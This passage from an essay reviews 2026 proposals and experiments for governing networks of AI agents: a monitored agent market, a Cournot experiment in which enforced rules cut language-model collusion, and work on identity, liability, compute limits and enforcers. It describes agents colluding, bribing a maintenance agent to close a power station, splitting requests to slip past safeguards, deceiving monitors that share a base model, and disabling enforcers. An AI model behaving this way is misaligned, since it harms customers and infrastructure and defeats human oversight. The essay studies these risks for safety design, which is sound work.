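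*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed plans of this kind. It starts from the prediction that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In the paper's example, four agents together write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One plans the report and asks a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them.

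Cost is the main reason to expect this. A business won't pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist does the job well enough, and standard communication protocols make specialists easy to combine. The result might also take everyone by surprise. A developer can test a single model before release, but a network has no release date, and its abilities could jump when somebody adds an agent that is better at dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve.

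The prediction was more convincing in 2025, when most models still struggled with software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. A single model needs specialists less as it becomes able to do more itself. But the proposed safeguards don't depend on the prediction, because general systems would also trade and work with one another.

### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside law.

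Suppose a trading agent has bet on a high electricity price and wants a power station to close on a cold evening. The market gives it no access to the station's controls because it registered as a trader, so it offers a maintenance agent money for an "urgent inspection". Both agents have unforgeable digital identities tied to their legal owners. The offer passes through a monitored gateway and goes into a log that nobody can alter. The maintenance agent has paid a deposit, which it will lose if it acts maliciously. A smart contract, a program that pays out when set conditions are met, holds the trader's money. A simple program cannot determine whether an inspection is really urgent, so an AI judge decides.

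The maintenance agent should refuse, because agents must pass tests of alignment and resistance to manipulation before they enter the market. If it accepts, monitors may notice that the trader profits whenever this station closes, and an automatic circuit breaker can freeze the deal until a person reviews it. If the station closes anyway, investigators can use the log to trace the deal to the trader's owner. A court can then make the owner pay, and an insurer can raise the owner's premium or refuse cover.

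A clever trader could still get past the safeguards, for instance by asking each of ten agents for a small delay that looks harmless on its own. Tomašev and colleagues accept that every safeguard can fail and rely on them failing for different reasons. But if the AI judge, the monitor and the maintenance agent all run on the same base model, the same deception might work on all three.

Rules would also have to make good behaviour profitable, because safety checks take time and money, and careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let an agent charge more, and taxes on harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes searching slower for everyone else. Somebody would have to measure the harm, which is easier for redundant text than for a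 small increase in the risk of a blackout.

The plan from Tomašev and colleagues requires every agent to be individually aligned, which is the main difficulty for supporters of managed misalignment. It is better suited to catching the remaining faults of mostly aligned agents than to replacing alignment. The plan would also separate the market from critical infrastructure and have people approve outputs that affect the real world. But an AI that controls a power grid has to be connected to it, and it may make decisions faster than anyone can approve them.

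### An experiment with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforced rules reduce collusion between language models. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to produce in a Cournot market, where the price falls as total output rises. The firms couldn't message each other, but they could see the quantities, prices and profits of the last 30 rounds.

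The firms can collude by each taking one product. In a simplified version, suppose the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both firms compete in both products, each firm makes 40 units of each, the price is 60, and each firm earns 1,600 per round. If each firm takes one product for itself and makes 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

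The researchers compared three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the firms' prompts, and a governance graph. The graph is a public rulebook that lists a firm's possible standings and what moves it from one to another. A firm starts as active, can receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension, and can earn its way back. An ordinary program called the Oracle looks for suspicious patterns, such as each firm specialising in one product. Another program, the Controller, applies only the penalties in the rulebook and logs each one. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion paper with the same main title, points out that regulators could inspect such a rulebook without seeing any company's private code.

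Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had almost no effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. But enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and the same-model pairs 3.0, so having competitors from different developers did not protect customers.

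The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the rating is based on specialisation and market concentration, the same two things the Oracle punished. A pair that found another way to keep prices high could have received a good rating. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines probably account for part of that. The firms under enforcement also received a notice each round about their standing and how to improve it, so some of the effect may come from the advice rather than the penalties.

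Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain deterrence with a simple condition. Collusion doesn't pay if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the probability that colluding leads to a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. In the simplified market, Δπ is 200. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it at least 32% of the time.

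The same condition shows why the result is weak evidence about superintelligence. The Oracle saw every quantity, and the Controller took fines directly from the firms' profits. A superintelligent agent might lower p by hiding what it does, lower S by moving its assets out of reach, or disable the Controller. If it could gain control of the whole grid, Δπ might exceed any fine. The experiment is good evidence that current models respond to penalties better than to instructions, but it did not test penalties on an agent that could resist them.

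### What works against human cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how the methods governments have long used against collusion between companies might apply to AI agents. The paper proposes these uses without testing them, and it identifies serious obstacles to each.

Fines are the most familiar method. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. An AI agent could lose reward during training, lose access to tools, or be removed from the market. The paper describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms colluded less as the penalty for charging above-average prices rose, and a large enough penalty almost eliminated collusion. But if coordination emerges from many small adjustments, investigators may be unable to tell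 which agent is responsible. A developer can also change a banned agent slightly and relaunch it under a new name.

Leniency programmes break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck manufacturers' cartel. The company that runs the grid could reward a monitor for reporting a controller. But agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that drifted into collusion during training may also be unable to confess, because nothing in it represents its behaviour as collusion.

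Monitoring should be easier with AI agents than with people, because agents can log every message and action. Telling collusion from similarity is harder, because two controllers trained on the same data may both raise prices on a cold evening without coordinating. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers an investigation, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead publish the rules. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice an enforcer abusing its power.

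Regulators can also design markets in which collusion is difficult. With sealed bids, a cartel member can secretly undercut the others and win the contract before they can punish it. Designers of AI markets could delay information about competitors, change which agents deal with each other, and mix models from different developers. The evidence on mixing is divided. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which diversity reduced collusion, but diversity made no clear difference in the Cournot experiment. Restricting communication also has drawbacks, because neighbouring grid controllers need to communicate during a storm, and an agent that can't communicate can't report a conspiracy.

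### Identity and liability

Nearly all these measures require people to know which agent did what and who is responsible for it. Governments have begun to work on this. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for software acting on their behalf. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the government narrowed its plan so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each. Experts warned that the register could create security risks and miss its goals.

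*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft proposal for a US government project on identifying AI agents. The project would look at ways to trace an agent's actions back to the person or organisation that authorised them (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*).

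A register only helps if banks, websites and power stations refuse to deal with unregistered agents, because an agent with something to hide won't register voluntarily. Bans are also difficult to apply to agents that can be copied. If every copy of a banned controller starts with a clean record, the ban achieves nothing, but if every copy inherits the ban, one controller's mistake in a single region could shut down the grid in all the others. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on economic institutions for AI agents, lists when copies should inherit debts and reputations as an open research question.

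Once people know whose agent caused the harm, somebody has to pay for it. Four UK regulators told ministers in November that existing law already applies to companies launching personal AI agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*. Responsibility is harder to assign when a group of agents causes the harm. For such groups, Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar to company law, under which a firm can be held responsible without establishing which employee was at fault.

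Holding owners liable works for ordinary damage. But if an agent causes a blackout costing €10 billion and its owner has €1 million, the owner can pay only a ten-thousandth of the bill. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would refuse to cover the most dangerous agents. Liability gives owners a good reason not to switch on an agent they can't control, but it does nothing to restrain the agent once it is running.

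### Limits on computing power

A group of agents that gains most of the computing power could ignore fines and exclusion. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to stop any agent, owner or group from collecting too much computing power. They suggest taxes on dangerous accumulation and automatic quotas for agents that suddenly take more resources or create many new agents. Barriers inside the market would also keep agents in different areas from combining freely.

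A limit on each agent isn't enough, because agents can cooperate. If each may hold up to 10% of the computing power, six working together can hold 60%. To limit the group, inspectors would first have to solve the problem of detecting collusion. The proposed limits also apply only inside the market, so they don't cover a company that trains a superintelligence in its own data centre, or a government that takes over several such companies. Limiting these companies and governments requires the kind of inspection that a slowdown would need.

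### Training for cooperation

A plural ecosystem would rely less on rules if its agents were better at living with others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AI systems as if the world didn't react to them. They train the systems on fixed text and reward models, and test them on fixed benchmarks. For example, a power grid controller might learn from old records that people use little power at 2 a.m. and offer it cheaply then. Every car charger in the country would respond, making 2 a.m. the new peak, and the old records would no longer be a good guide to demand.

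Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence could not predict how others will react, because nobody has data on a world that already contains the new system, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and the possible combinations are too numerous to model. This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but the controller only needs to detect after a few nights that 2 a.m. has become busy. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a correct prediction doesn't give a system the right to decide for people, who need a recognised way to object, and this argument holds however intelligent the system is.

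Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems among partners that adapt, and to check whether people keep the skills they need for oversight. Radiologists who always work with AI, for example, may become worse at catching its errors. Such tests are hard to design because a system's results depend on its partners. A controller that does well among honest traders might do badly among dishonest ones. The researchers say no existing test meets all their requirements.

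Training agents to cooperate could also make them better at colluding. According to Trivedi and colleagues, cooperation evolves when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheats. Cartels depend on the same conditions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had some training in working with others, and they worked together against an outsider. Training would therefore have to reward agents for how they treat people outside the group.

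Trivedi and colleagues also answer the objection that many systems can fail in more ways than a single system can. They reply that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other software that react to it. This is true, but it shows only that a single system needs the same training, not that several superintelligences would be safer.

The main conditions for a safe plural ecosystem, and how far people have got with them, are as follows.

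| Condition | Measure | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can trace an agent to its owner | Registers and digital identities | Draft laws and proposals |
| Somebody pays for harm | Liability, deposits, insurance | Law covers companies; rules for copies and groups remain open |
| Collusion costs more than it earns | Detection and penalties | Reduced collusion in a simulated two-firm market |
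| No group controls most computing power | Quotas and taxes | Proposals |
| Agents cope with others who adapt | Training and tests with adaptive partners | Early research |
| Nobody can take over the enforcer | Separated powers | Untested designs |

### Who would enforce the rules

If a court orders a superintelligent grid controller to stop trading and the controller refuses, somebody has to freeze its money or cut the power to its computers. An enforcer that can do this to every AI system, even if they all resist together, is close to what Bostrom called a singleton. If the enforcer can't do this, the systems can ignore it. And if the enforcer has to be as intelligent as the systems, it must be an AI that people can trust, which the plan assumes nobody can build.

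Tomašev and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their plan needs some central infrastructure, and they warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it and even use it as a weapon. *AgentCity* (2026), a design in which agents make and apply rules for one another, doesn't solve this problem because it assumes that the four clerk agents running its institutions are trustworthy. Its claims are also hypotheses that a future experiment would have to test.

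The enforcer doesn't always need to be intelligent. The Oracle and the Controller in the Cournot experiment were ordinary programs, which people can understand and don't have to align. An equally simple program could cut off a data centre that draws more electricity than its permit allows. Such programs answer the objection for rules that are easy to check, but they don't help with deciding whether an inspection was really urgent, and the agents might still hack them or persuade an engineer to change them.

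A common reply to the worry about a singleton is that courts bind governments without ruling over them. A court has no army, so it relies on police, officials and banks to carry out its orders, and no one institution controls all the others. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents, in which separate bodies write the rules, do the work and check the results before anyone acts on them. For the grid, a regulator could set the limits, a court could settle disputes and a separate company could control the switches.

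Separated powers protect well against tyranny, but they don't prevent a singleton. Bostrom's democratic world republic could have independent courts and still be one. Where no common authority exists, as between countries, courts have much more trouble binding the powerful. Supporters of many AI systems may therefore have to accept a singleton for a few purposes, such as preventing takeovers, and try to divide power within it.

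A large gap in ability is a more serious problem for the comparison with courts. Courts can already bind actors that have far more money and expertise than they do. A competition authority with a few hundred employees can fine a giant company because the company needs banks, staff and customers who respect the law, and because judges can follow the evidence once experts explain it. Human institutions also rely on people's conscience and concern for their reputation. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) argues that rules for AI agents have to work through formal penalties alone, because we can't assume that agents have adopted our values.

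These supports weaken as the gap grows. A superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories would no longer need people who respect the law, and judges might not understand the evidence even if it were explained to them. Dividing power would also achieve less against a more persuasive agent. Suppose an agent must deceive three separate bodies to get its way, and its chances with each are independent. If it has a 10% chance of deceiving each one, it deceives all three 0.1% of the time. If it has a 90% chance with each, it succeeds 73% of the time.

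The judges could use AI to keep up, but they would need either an AI adviser they can trust, which requires alignment, or rival advisers that expose each other's lies, which requires AI systems to check one another instead of colluding. Courts can therefore organise a balance of power among AI systems but can't create one. Courts would be most useful while AI systems still depend on things that people control, such as electricity, chips and repairs. During that time, a rule that keeps people in charge of the data centres' power supply may matter more than a long code of conduct for the AI agents running there.
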